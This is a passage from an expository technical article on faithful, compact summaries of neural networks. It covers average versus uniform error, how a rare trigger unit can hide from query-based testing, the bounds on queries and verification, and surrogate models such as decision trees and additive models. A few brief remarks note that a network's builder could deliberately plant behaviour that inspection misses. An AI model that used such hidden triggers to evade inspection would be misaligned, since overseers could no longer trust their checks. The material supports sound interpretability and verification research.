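# Compact summaries of neural network functions for inspection

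## What is a faithful summary of a neural network?

A summary of a neural network is a smaller object, such as a short formula, a decision tree, a list of active features, or a proof of a bound, meant to tell an inspector what the network computes. The inspector may be a bank employee who owes a rejected applicant a reason, or a researcher looking for behaviour that ordinary testing missed. Neither can read the network directly, since large language models consist of hundreds of billions of numbers. A summary is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the network, but agreement has several meanings, and a summary can do very well on one and badly on another.

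### Networks, layers and transformers

A network is a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the fields of a loan application, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score. It computes the result in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds constants known as biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer then has the form

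$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 .$$

Each entry of the hidden layer is called a unit, or neuron. The weights and biases together are called the parameters, and training adjusts them in small, repeated steps that reduce the error on examples.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses about the smallest useful example, the absolute value function, written as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Only the first unit is on for positive $x$ and only the second for negative $x$, so the graph has two straight pieces. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, though it may have far too many pieces to list.

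Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, essentially the small network above) work on each position separately. In the notation of a 2026 review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an attention layer with heads $h$ changes the stream from $x_i$ to $x_i+\sum_h h(x_i)$, and the MLP layer $m$ after it adds $m(x_{i+1})$. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Some researchers treat depth as time and the stream as a state that each layer updates. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts,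 2026) starts from the observation that every such update has a local linear description.

### Why the weights are not yet a description

In one sense, a network's parameters are already a complete description of it, because anyone who has them can compute $f$ at any input. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares them to the binary file of a compiled program, which determines everything the program does, but which a person has to reverse engineer to answer even a simple question about it. Programmers make a program easier to understand by dividing its memory into variables that they can understand one at a time. Neurons are the obvious candidates for variables in a network, but many respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which also makes the meaning of a weight between two of them unclear.

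Making a network smaller does not by itself make it easier to understand. Rounding every weight from 16 bits to 4 saves three quarters of the memory but leaves the same tangle of connections. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, borrow a distinction from logic programming between what a program means and how it runs. A programmer can reorganise how a program runs, usually to make it faster, as long as its meaning stays the same. Interpretability researchers reorganise a network to make it easier to understand, and the result can take more storage than the original. For example, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, note that transcoders, which are sparse stand-ins for a network's layers, use significantly wider layers than the model they replace. But fewer parts are active on any one input,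 so an inspector has less to read to follow one computation.

### Measuring compactness

The simplest measure of compactness is the number of terms in a formula, features in a list, or linear pieces in a graph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this parsimony and criticize it for counting a very complicated entity the same as a trivial one. They also consider conciseness, which is the length of the description in bits, and complexity in the strict sense, which is the length of the shortest program that generates the description and which no algorithm can compute in general.

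Counting terms and counting bits can rank two summaries in opposite orders. Suppose a summary describes a network's internal state by naming the active features from a dictionary, with an 8-bit strength for each. If the dictionary has $2^{15}$ entries, naming one takes 15 bits, so 20 active features take $20\times(15+8)=460$ bits. A dictionary of $2^{25}$ entries might need only 15 active features, but they take $15\times(25+8)=495$ bits, not counting the bits needed to send the larger dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) therefore defines the length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to transmit it and looks for the shortest explanation whose error stays below a chosen $\varepsilon$. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching from counts to bits gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and discouraged dictionaries that split one feature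 into many.

Another measure of compactness is the work needed to check the summary, such as the number of operations in a proof that the network's accuracy exceeds some bound. A short formula is not compact in this sense if the only way to verify it is to run the network on every input.

### Average error and uniform error

Compactness means little without a condition on error, since the shortest summary of any network is "the output is always zero". Gauderis and colleagues therefore minimise complexity subject to a minimum faithfulness that the user sets. They can separate complexity from faithfulness because the network is known exactly, so any disagreement with it is a defect of the summary, whereas a scientist fitting noisy data must allow for disagreement caused by the noise.

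Write $g$ for the summary, $\mathcal D$ for a probability distribution over inputs and $X$ for the set of all inputs in question. The average error and the uniform error are

$$E_{\text{avg}}(g)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,|f(x)-g(x)|,\qquad E_{\text{unif}}(g)=\sup_{x\in X}|f(x)-g(x)| .$$

If $\mathcal D$ draws its inputs from $X$, the average error can never exceed the uniform error. Nothing comparable holds in the other direction. Take a network with twenty yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, that computes

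$$f(x)=x_1+10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{20}-19).$$

The ReLU unit outputs 0 unless all twenty inputs equal 1, in which case it outputs 1 and $f$ equals 11. The summary $g(x)=x_1$ is exactly right on all but one of the $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible inputs. Its uniform error is 10, but if every input is equally likely, its average error is $10/1{,}048{,}576$, or about 0.00001.

A small average error limits how common large errors are, because the probability of an error of at least $t$ is at most $E_{\text{avg}}/t$. It doesn't limit how large a rare error can be. The average error also depends on $\mathcal D$. If the all-ones input makes up a tenth of the cases after deployment, the average error of the same summary rises to 1.

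The gap between average and largest error also appears in ordinary training, without a contrived trigger. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy is Intractable*, trained a network to imitate a wavy function of a single variable from 1,000 sample points. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. Although this experiment used a network to imitate a formula, the average error can also be much smaller than the largest when a simple model imitates a network.

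Average error is the sensible measure for describing ordinary traffic, or for estimating how often a model will flag a transaction next month if customers stay the same. It's the wrong measure for a claim that something never happens. Berner and colleagues list security-critical uses, such as face-recognition logins, among the cases that call for uniform accuracy. They also include any use in which the inputs after deployment differ from those used to measure the error.

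### Agreement of decisions and of mechanism

Many inspectors care about the network's decision rather than its exact score, which matters only because it falls above or below a cut-off. If a lender approves applicants who score above 0.5, a summary that returns 0.9 where the network returns 0.6 still gets the decision right, but one that returns 0.499 where the network returns 0.501 gets it wrong. Inspectors who are checking approval rates or reviewing outcomes can therefore measure faithfulness by the share of inputs on which the two decisions match. Like other averages, this share can hide errors on rare inputs. With a cut-off of 5, the twenty-input network and its summary disagree on only one of about a million inputs, but an attacker who knew of that input would need only that one.

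All of these measures compare outputs. Gauderis and colleagues call this agreement behavioural faithfulness. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. The difference matters because two procedures can give the same answers on every input tested and different answers on others. Even procedures that always agree can use different steps, as two sorting algorithms do.

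Olah's toy model shows how such a mismatch can arise. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. Olah trained a transcoder on its inputs and outputs, with a penalty that favours few active units. One input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a unit that recognises this input and produces the right answer for it, which incurs a smaller penalty than using three separate units. The original network contains no such unit, so an inspector reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised an example. Adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians (the matrices of first derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs) largely removed the false unit. Olah presents these results as preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful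 Circuits* reports a related failure in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced multi-step computations with sums of single-step ones.

Agreement of mechanism is the right measure when someone wants to edit a network or predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. A monthly error forecast doesn't need it, and establishing it would take a lot of extra work.

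### Local and global summaries

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses one definition for both global and local summaries, which it calls explanations. Given a region $A$ of the input space, a measure of error on $A$ and a measure of complexity, the explanations are the low-complexity models among those whose error on $A$ is close to the minimum. An explanation is global if $A$ is the whole domain and local if $A$ is a small region around a particular input.

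How much does good behaviour on $A$ guarantee elsewhere? *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits the overall average error $F$ into two parts,

$$F=\mathbb P[A]\,R+\mathbb P[\bar A]\,\mathbb E[\ell\mid\bar A],$$

where $\ell$ is the error on a single input, $R$ its average inside $A$, and $\bar A$ everything outside. Suppose $A$ holds 1% of the inputs. A linear explanation that is perfect inside $A$ and wrong by 4 on average outside has $R=0$ and $F=3.96$. In the other direction the formula does give a guarantee, since $R$ can be no larger than $F/\mathbb P[A]$, but a weak one: an overall error of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.1 inside the region.

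Even for a single input, how faithful an explanation is depends on the test used. Local explanations are often short lists of the features that mattered. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the listed features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when they are deleted. These tests can rank explanations differently. For example, take the score $0.6\max(x_1,x_2)+0.4x_3$ at the point where all three features equal 1. Keeping only $x_1$ preserves 0.6 of the score and keeping only $x_3$ preserves 0.4, so $x_1$ ranks higher on sufficiency. Deleting $x_1$ changes nothing because $x_2$ still equals 1, whereas deleting $x_3$ lowers the score by 0.4, so $x_3$ ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

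Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur between these two tests, and between each of them and a third, which checks whether importance scores predict changes in the output. They argue that the tests check different claims, and that the explanation's use must determine which claim matters. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful to the model, but the interpretation doesn't prescribe a single method for choosing them.

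A collection of accurate local summaries can fail to be a faithful global summary. In a counterexample from Bushnaq and colleagues, each training input gets its own small, made-up component, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is declared the only one that matters there. Every local description is short and exact, but the collection is a lookup table that doesn't show how the network works or what it will do on a new input. To exclude such tables, Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing any combination of the components that supposedly don't matter on an input leaves the output unchanged. The components that explain one input can then be combined with those that explain another, and the combined set still reproduces the network's output on both.

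Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a language model with 67 million parameters by searching for the most damaging combination of removals. The removals changed the output by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical) of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts can therefore change the output drastically, and they leave open how much robustness is enough for local explanations to combine into a global one.

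### Queries and weights

An inspector with query access can choose inputs and observe outputs, as outsiders using a commercial model usually can. An inspector with weight access can also read the parameters and watch the internal activations. Query access is enough to fit a surrogate, a simpler model of the network's inputs and outputs. Comparing mechanisms requires weight access, as the lookup table above shows, since Bushnaq and colleagues could construct it without referring to the model's internals.

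In the twenty-input example, ten thousand random queries have just under a 1% chance of including the all-ones input, and if they miss it, the summary $g(x)=x_1$ passes every test. Someone who reads the weights finds a unit with twenty weights of 1 and a bias of $-19$, and can work out in a minute when it switches on. Units in real networks aren't this easy to read, so an inspector with access to the weights still needs a method for interpreting them. But querying has severe limits, since Berner and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to guarantee a small uniform error for every ReLU network of a given architecture grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even if the inspector chooses each query based on all the earlier answers.

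## Why are high-dimensional functions hard to summarise?

The simplest way to summarise a function is to tabulate it on a grid and fill in the gaps. With one input between 0 and 1, ten grid points give a rough picture. Two inputs at the same spacing take 100 points, and 20 inputs take $10^{20}$. At a billion points a second, a computer would need more than 3,000 years to fill in that table, and the table would be far larger than any network it was meant to describe. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. Twenty is also a small number of inputs, since even a handwritten digit stored as a 28-by-28 image has 784.

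A grid is a crude method, but if the function is known only to be smooth, choosing the points better or filling in the gaps better does not help much.

### Hiding a bump between the samples

Mathematicians measure smoothness by the number $r$ of derivatives that exist and stay below a fixed bound. With $r=1$, the function merely can't change too fast. By a classical result, which Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026), in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, review, any method that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every such function of $d$ inputs needs on the order of

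$$\varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

evaluations. For $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives $10^{20}$ evaluations if $r=1$, $10^{10}$ if $r=2$ and $10^5$ if $r=4$, leaving out constant factors that depend on $d$ and $r$. Smoothness helps a great deal, but it has to keep pace with the number of inputs.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an inspector evaluates a function at $m$ points and gets 0 every time. Cut the unit cube into about $2m$ equal small cubes, each with side $h\approx(2m)^{-1/d}$. At least half of them contain no sample. A smooth bump that is zero outside one of these empty cubes gives the same values at all $m$ points as the zero function, so any summary based on these values must be wrong by at least half the bump's height for one of the two. Under the bound on the derivatives, the bump's maximum height is proportional to $h^r$. Pushing the error below $\varepsilon$ therefore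 requires $h^r$ to be of order $\varepsilon$, and $m$ to be of order $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$.

The same bound holds however the inspector turns the answers into a summary, whether as a polynomial, a decision tree or a neural network. Mhaskar and colleagues stress that the curse arises when the inspector collects information about the function, before the choice of approximation method matters. Switching to average error doesn't help either, because a smooth function can have a bump in every empty cube at once. Those cubes fill at least half the volume, so the average error is also of order $h^r$.

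### Recovering a ReLU network from queries

A trained network has a limited number of parameters, and an inspector may know its architecture. As the previous section mentioned, Berner and colleagues prove that this knowledge doesn't remove the exponential cost. Their theorem covers all ReLU networks with $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, $L$ layers of width at most $3d$, and weights and biases within a bound $c$. The inspector knows all of this, receives exact answers, may choose points adaptively or at random, and has unlimited computing time. For every network in the class, the inspector must produce a summary with a uniform error of at most $\varepsilon$. The number of queries then satisfies

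$$m\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\Omega}{32\,d}\right)^{d}\varepsilon^{-d}.$$

The factor $\Omega$ depends on how the bound $c$ limits the weights. If it limits only the size of each one, then $\Omega=c^L(3d)^{L-1}/48$.

The proof hides a bump again, and the main technical work is to build one from ReLU units within the limits on the weights. Without those limits the construction is short. The function

$$T(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$$

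is a tent, with height 1 at $t=0$ and height 0 wherever $|t|\ge1$. Using one tent per input, which takes $3d$ units, define

$$\vartheta(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(T(M(x_1-y_1))+\dots+T(M(x_d-y_d))-(d-1)\big).$$

The sum exceeds $d-1$ only if every tent is above zero, so $\vartheta$ is zero unless $x$ lies within $1/M$ of the point $y$ in every coordinate. The twenty-input network in the previous section used the same trick, with a unit that switched on only when all the inputs equalled 1.

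Choosing points adaptively doesn't help, because an inspector who sees only zeros chooses the same points as for a network that is zero everywhere, and the bump can lie between them. Choosing points at random doesn't help either. If the bump can lie in any cell of a sufficiently fine grid, at least half the cells contain none of the points the inspector draws, so the expected error is large for some position of the bump.

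Berner and colleagues give an example with 15 inputs ($d$), 7 layers ($L$), weights of at most 2 ($c$) and an error of 1/1024. The bound is then $2^d c^{dL}(3d)^{d(L-2)}$, or about $10^{160}$ queries, which they note is more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The largest network in this class has only 11,116 weights and biases, so its full description fits in a small file, but no feasible number of queries could reconstruct it with certainty.

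Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the form $m\le C^d\varepsilon^{-d}$. Bounded weights limit how fast the output can change, so an inspector can sample finely enough to treat the function as constant around each sample. This simple method already achieves the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. In the same example the upper bound is about $10^{243}$, and they conjecture that neither bound is optimal.

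These numbers are enormous in large part because the networks in the example can be very steep. If the squares of the weights in each layer sum to at most 1, and so do the squares of the biases, then for 15 inputs the lower bound imposes no requirement until $\varepsilon$ falls below 1/11,520. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strong limits on the weights, the exponential growth appears only at very fine accuracies. The theorem is therefore most discouraging when the network has large weights or the inspector needs high accuracy.

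Average error is much easier to control for this class. A bump whose sides are a fifth as long as the cube's fills only about $3\times10^{-11}$ of a 15-dimensional cube, so missing it hardly affects the average. A general smooth function could have bumps across half the cube, which would make the average error large, but a network with few parameters isn't that flexible. Standard learning theory shows that on the order of $D/\varepsilon^2$ samples bring the mean squared error down to $\varepsilon$, where $D$ measures the flexibility of the class and grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This bound doesn't cover the time needed to find the best fit.

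Berner and colleagues also trained 8,640 "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks, and found the same kind of gap between average and largest error as with the wavy function in the previous section. In one case they traced the gap to narrow spikes in the teacher that fell between the samples. The teachers had only one or three inputs, so the experiment can't show the exponential growth.

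The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that every method fails on some network in the class. Berner and colleagues leave to future work whether methods also fail on typical networks, and whether similar bounds hold for convolutional networks and transformers. Extra knowledge about the function can remove the difficulty. For instance, if a one-variable function is known to be a polynomial of degree less than $m$, then $m$ samples determine it exactly. An inspector looking for accidental errors might reasonably hope that the worst case is rare. That hope is less reasonable if someone may have planted the behaviour on purpose, since whoever builds the network can choose where the bump goes.

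### Reading the weights instead

The theorem does not apply to an inspector who has the weights, because those 11,116 numbers already determine the function and sampling would add no information. The remaining difficulty is computational. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems.

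Given the right activation pattern (which ReLU units are on and which are off), it is easy to check that a network's output reaches some threshold somewhere in a box of inputs. Fixing the pattern makes the network linear, so standard linear programming can do the check. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ conceivable patterns, or about $10^{90}$.

A short construction shows why no general shortcut is likely. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find yes-or-no values for $n$ variables that make $K$ clauses true, each of the form "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Let the variables be network inputs between 0 and 1, and represent that clause by

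$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big),$$

which for inputs of 0 and 1 equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For each variable $x_i$, add $|x_i-\tfrac12|$, which two ReLU units can compute and which reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12$ only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The total reaches $K+n/2$ exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. Anyone who could quickly find the maximum of every ReLU network, even with a single hidden layer, could therefore solve every satisfiability problem.

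The same network's output is never negative, so its maximum is also the uniform error of the summary "the output is always zero". Computing the uniform error of the simplest possible summary is therefore intractable in general, even with full access to the weights.

The bound on queries is the stronger of the two obstacles, because it holds however much computing power the inspector has and requires no unproven assumption. The hardness of verification depends on the widely believed conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, and even if that is true, many individual networks may still be easy to verify.

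### Structure that avoids the exponential cost

Functions with special structure can be much cheaper to describe. One such structure is composition, where a function of many inputs is built from functions of a few. Mhaskar and colleagues give an example with five inputs and seven component functions, none of which takes more than three inputs. If every component has smoothness $r=1$, a network that follows this structure needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, while a method that ignores it needs $\varepsilon^{-5}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is roughly a million against ten billion. (The review prints the exponents as 1/3 and 1/5, which must be a slip, since its own general bound gives 3 and 5.)

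The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a function combines its 20 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on through five levels. It consists of 19 functions of two inputs each. If none of them amplifies errors in its inputs, each can have an error of 0.02 while the total error stays within 0.1. Each function needs about 2,500 grid points for that accuracy, so the whole function needs fewer than 50,000 points instead of $10^{20}$.

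Composition alone is not enough, though, because the components must also be smooth. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, *every* continuous function of $d$ inputs can be built from one-variable functions and addition, but the one-variable functions can be extremely irregular. Vitushkin proved that for every $r$, some functions with $r$ continuous derivatives can't be composed from equally smooth functions of fewer variables. Mhaskar and colleagues add that one function can have many compositional forms, and a badly chosen one can be worse than using none.

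An inspector also has to know a function's compositional structure before using it to reduce the number of samples. The bump $\vartheta$ is compositional, consisting of $d$ tents, a sum and one more ReLU. Its description is very short, but an inspector limited to queries may never find the bump. The 50,000 points in the example above were evaluations of the separate components, which an inspector who sees only the final output can't query.

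Depth also affects how many parameters a network needs to approximate a function. *Lower bounds for artificial neural network approximations* (Grohs, Ibragimov et al., 2021) constructs a sequence of functions, one for each number of inputs $d$. Networks with on the order of $d$ hidden layers can approximate these functions using at most about $d^3$ parameters. If the number of hidden layers grows more slowly, like $d^{1-\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$, the number of parameters has to grow exponentially in $d^\delta$. This holds even when the error is averaged over normally distributed inputs, with limits on the size of the weights. An inspector who replaces a deep network with a shallow model to simplify it may therefore need an exponentially larger one. However, the functions were specially constructed, and the result doesn't show that trained networks compute anything similar.

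Andrew Barron identified a class of functions that even shallow networks can approximate well in high dimension. Any reasonable function is a mixture of waves, and its Fourier transform $\hat f(\omega)$ records how much of each frequency $\omega$ the mixture contains. Barron's condition limits the total amount of high-frequency content:

$$\int_{\mathbb R^d}(1+|\omega|^2)^{1/2}\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega<\infty .$$

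For every such function, some network with one hidden layer of $N$ units approximates it on the unit ball with a root-mean-square error of order $1/\sqrt N$, whatever the number of inputs. The condition lets us write $f$ as an average over infinitely many units. Drawing $N$ of them at random estimates that average, much as an opinion poll estimates a population's views, and the error shrinks at the same rate. An error of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000 units, times a constant that depends on the value of the integral and can grow with $d$.

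Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, study a class of functions closely related to the one defined by Barron's condition, made up of averages of network units. For ReLU units, more than $d/2+1$ continuous derivatives are known to guarantee that a function belongs to the class, and Na and Yang prove that fewer than $d/2$ do not. With 20 inputs, twelve derivatives are enough and nine are not. But a function with more than $d/2+1$ derivatives already avoids the curse, since the classical requirement of $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ is then below $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the number of units that Barron's theorem requires. The class adds functions with little smoothness but a simple form, such as a single ReLU unit, which has a kink but takes only a few numbers to write down.

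Mhaskar and colleagues object to the claim that theorems of this kind overcome the curse of dimensionality, because the random-sampling argument proves that a good network exists but doesn't show how to find it from values of the function. Na and Yang show that training can also be very slow. For some functions with $r<d/2$ derivatives, they prove that the mean squared error of a shallow network can't fall faster than $t^{-4r/(d-2r)}$, where $t$ is the training time. With 100 inputs and two derivatives, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of $10^{24}$ units of time. Adding hidden units or training data doesn't help. The analysis treats training as a continuous process in an idealised limit and considers the worst target function, so it suggests that fitting shallow surrogates to general smooth functions can be slow but doesn't predict how any particular network will train.

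Some functions have many inputs but depend on only a few combinations of them. If $f(x)=g(Ax)$, where the matrix $A$ has $k$ rows, then once $A$ is known the cost falls from $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ to $\varepsilon^{-k/r}$. With two relevant directions, $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a hundred points are enough, whether the function has 20 inputs or 784. Mhaskar and colleagues cite results for the case $k=1$ in which deep convolutional networks approximate such functions about as efficiently as functions of one variable, although nothing in their architecture specifies the direction. An inspector who can compute gradients has a way to look for the matrix, because every gradient of $f$ is a combination of the rows of $A$. (Models in which only a few inputs interact at a time exploit a related kind of sparsity.)

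The inputs can also have structure. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Most possible 784-pixel images look like static, while handwritten digits vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant and stroke width. If the surface has $q$ dimensions and the summary only has to be accurate on it, $q$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. A small uniform error on the surface does not bound the error elsewhere, and an attacker can move an image off the surface by adding carefully chosen noise.

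### Counting bits instead of parameters

Most of the evidence that neural networks escape the curse counts parameters, which can mislead because a single real number can hold unlimited information. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, illustrate this with the formula

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. With suitable values of its three parameters, it approximates any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as desired. The information hasn't disappeared; it has moved into the digits of the parameters.

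Mao and Xu count the bits needed to store an approximation. There are at most $2^m$ different summaries of $m$ bits, so the best error any method can achieve is the smallest radius at which $2^m$ balls cover the class of functions. For functions of $d$ variables with $r$ derivatives and root-mean-square error, this radius is of order $m^{-r/d}$. Ordinary polynomials come within a logarithmic factor of it.

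Deep ReLU networks beat this limit only if size is measured in parameters rather than bits. With $N$ parameters they reach an error of order $N^{-2r/d}$, twice the classical exponent. But small changes to a weight in an early layer can grow at every later layer, so the weights have to be stored very precisely. In the construction that Mao and Xu analyse, each parameter takes on the order of $N^2$ bits. Measured in total bits $N_b$, the error they can prove is only $N_b^{-2r/(3d)}$, which is worse than for polynomials. For $d=20$, $r=2$ and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the deep network needs $10^5$ parameters where a polynomial needs $10^{10}$, but this construction takes $10^{15}$ bits, while the limit for any method is $10^{10}$. Mao and Xu note that a more careful construction might need fewer bits, though it couldn't go below that limit.

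The dimension-free rates can also be explained by the small size of the function class. The averages of ReLU units that shallow networks approximate so well take about as many bits to describe as the class of functions with $(d+3)/2$ derivatives, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Classical methods do equally well on classes that small. For example, sparse grids, which keep only a selected part of the full grid, reach an error of about $N^{-2}$ with $N$ parameters in any dimension, for functions whose mixed second derivatives are bounded. A good rate doesn't guarantee a small error, though, because the proven bound for sparse grids also contains a factor of $(\log N)^{3(d-1)}$, which is about $10^{65}$ for 20 inputs and a million parameters.

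Counting bits qualifies the claim that networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. For general smooth functions, the apparent advantage of deep networks comes from ignoring the bits needed to store their parameters precisely. Networks do avoid the curse for special classes of functions, but Mao and Xu attribute this to the functions rather than the network architecture. Their analysis concerns storage, so it doesn't affect the results on how many queries an inspector needs or how long verification takes.

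The same counting applies when the function being summarised is a network. At 16 bits per parameter, the network with 11,116 parameters takes up 177,856 bits, while a page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000. Many different settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. But if a class contains more than $2^{24{,}000}$ functions that differ from one another by more than twice the permitted error, no scheme can give every one of them an adequate one-page summary. Whether a particular trained network has a short summary therefore depends on the structure training has given it, and an inspector has to examine the network to find that structure.

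## When can a simpler model stand in for a network?

One way to look for structure in a network is to guess its form, fit a simple model of that form, and check how well the model fits. The inspector draws a set of inputs, records the network's output on each, and trains a readable model to reproduce those outputs. Because the network supplies the labels, the inspector can produce as many examples as the query budget allows. The fitted model is called a global surrogate if it is meant to match the network across the whole input domain. Finally, the inspector compares the fitted model with the network on inputs that were not used for fitting.

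For numerical outputs, the usual measure of agreement is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate. Perfect agreement gives 1, always predicting the network's average output gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. Like any average, $R^2$ can hide rare errors: it is about 0.9996 for the twenty-input network from the first section and its summary $g(x)=x_1$.

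### Decision trees

Approximating a network with a simpler model is a decades-old strategy. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) cites Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's work on extracting decision trees from networks as an early example. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input, with a prediction at the end of each path. A tree fitted to ordinary data soon runs short of examples because each question splits them into smaller groups. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN (1996), makes more examples by generating inputs that match the answers so far and labeling them with the network. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton fitted "soft" trees, in which each question combines all the input features and assigns a probability to each branch instead of choosing one. Ordinary gradient training can then adjust the whole tree, but a question that combines hundreds of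 pixels is harder to interpret.

Trees suit functions made of rules. A tree can describe the unit that switches on only when all twenty inputs equal 1 with twenty questions, since a single 0 settles the matter. A plain sum of twenty yes-or-no inputs is much worse. The total isn't certain until the tree has asked about every input, so an exact tree needs $2^{20}$ leaves, while a linear model needs twenty weights. (ReLU networks also have exact trees, built from their activation patterns, which the next section covers.)

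### Main effects and interactions

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. It is the beginning of a longer expansion, known as the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\sum_{i<j<k}f_{ijk}(x_i,x_j,x_k)+\dots$$

If the inputs are independent, averaging determines every term. The constant $f_0$ is the average output. The term $f_i(x_i)$ is the average output with input $i$ held at $x_i$, minus $f_0$. The pair term $f_{ij}$ is the average with both inputs held fixed, minus the constant and the two single-input terms, and so on. For the product of two inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, this gives

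$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big)+\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the function. Here each of the three non-constant terms contributes 1/16. The best additive surrogate therefore has an $R^2$ of 2/3, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance.

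With 100 inputs, the expansion has 100 single-input terms, 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and $2^{100}$ terms in all. It is a useful summary only if a few terms account for most of the variance, which is not true of some simple functions. The unit that activates only when all twenty inputs equal 1 can be written as a one-line rule, but its ANOVA expansion spreads the variance evenly over all $2^{20}-1$ non-constant terms, about a million. The twenty single-input terms together account for about 0.002% of the variance.

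Correlated inputs make the split ambiguous. Suppose $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Changing $x_1$ while drawing $x_2$ independently gives the effect of $x_1$ as the curve $x_1$. Averaging over the cases in which $x_1$ takes a given value gives $1.9x_1$, because $x_2$ tends to move with it. The first curve describes what happens if someone alters one field of an application, and the second describes what a high value in that field predicts among real applicants. The variance also no longer splits fully between the inputs. Each contributes 1 to the total of 3.8, and the remaining 1.8 comes from their covariance and can't be assigned to either one alone. If two yes-or-no inputs are always equal, then $x_1x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same function on the data, and no amount of data can distinguish an interaction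 from a single effect. An inspector can still query the network on combinations that never occur, but the surrogate then partly describes behaviour that never arises in use.

### Finding a few interactions among millions

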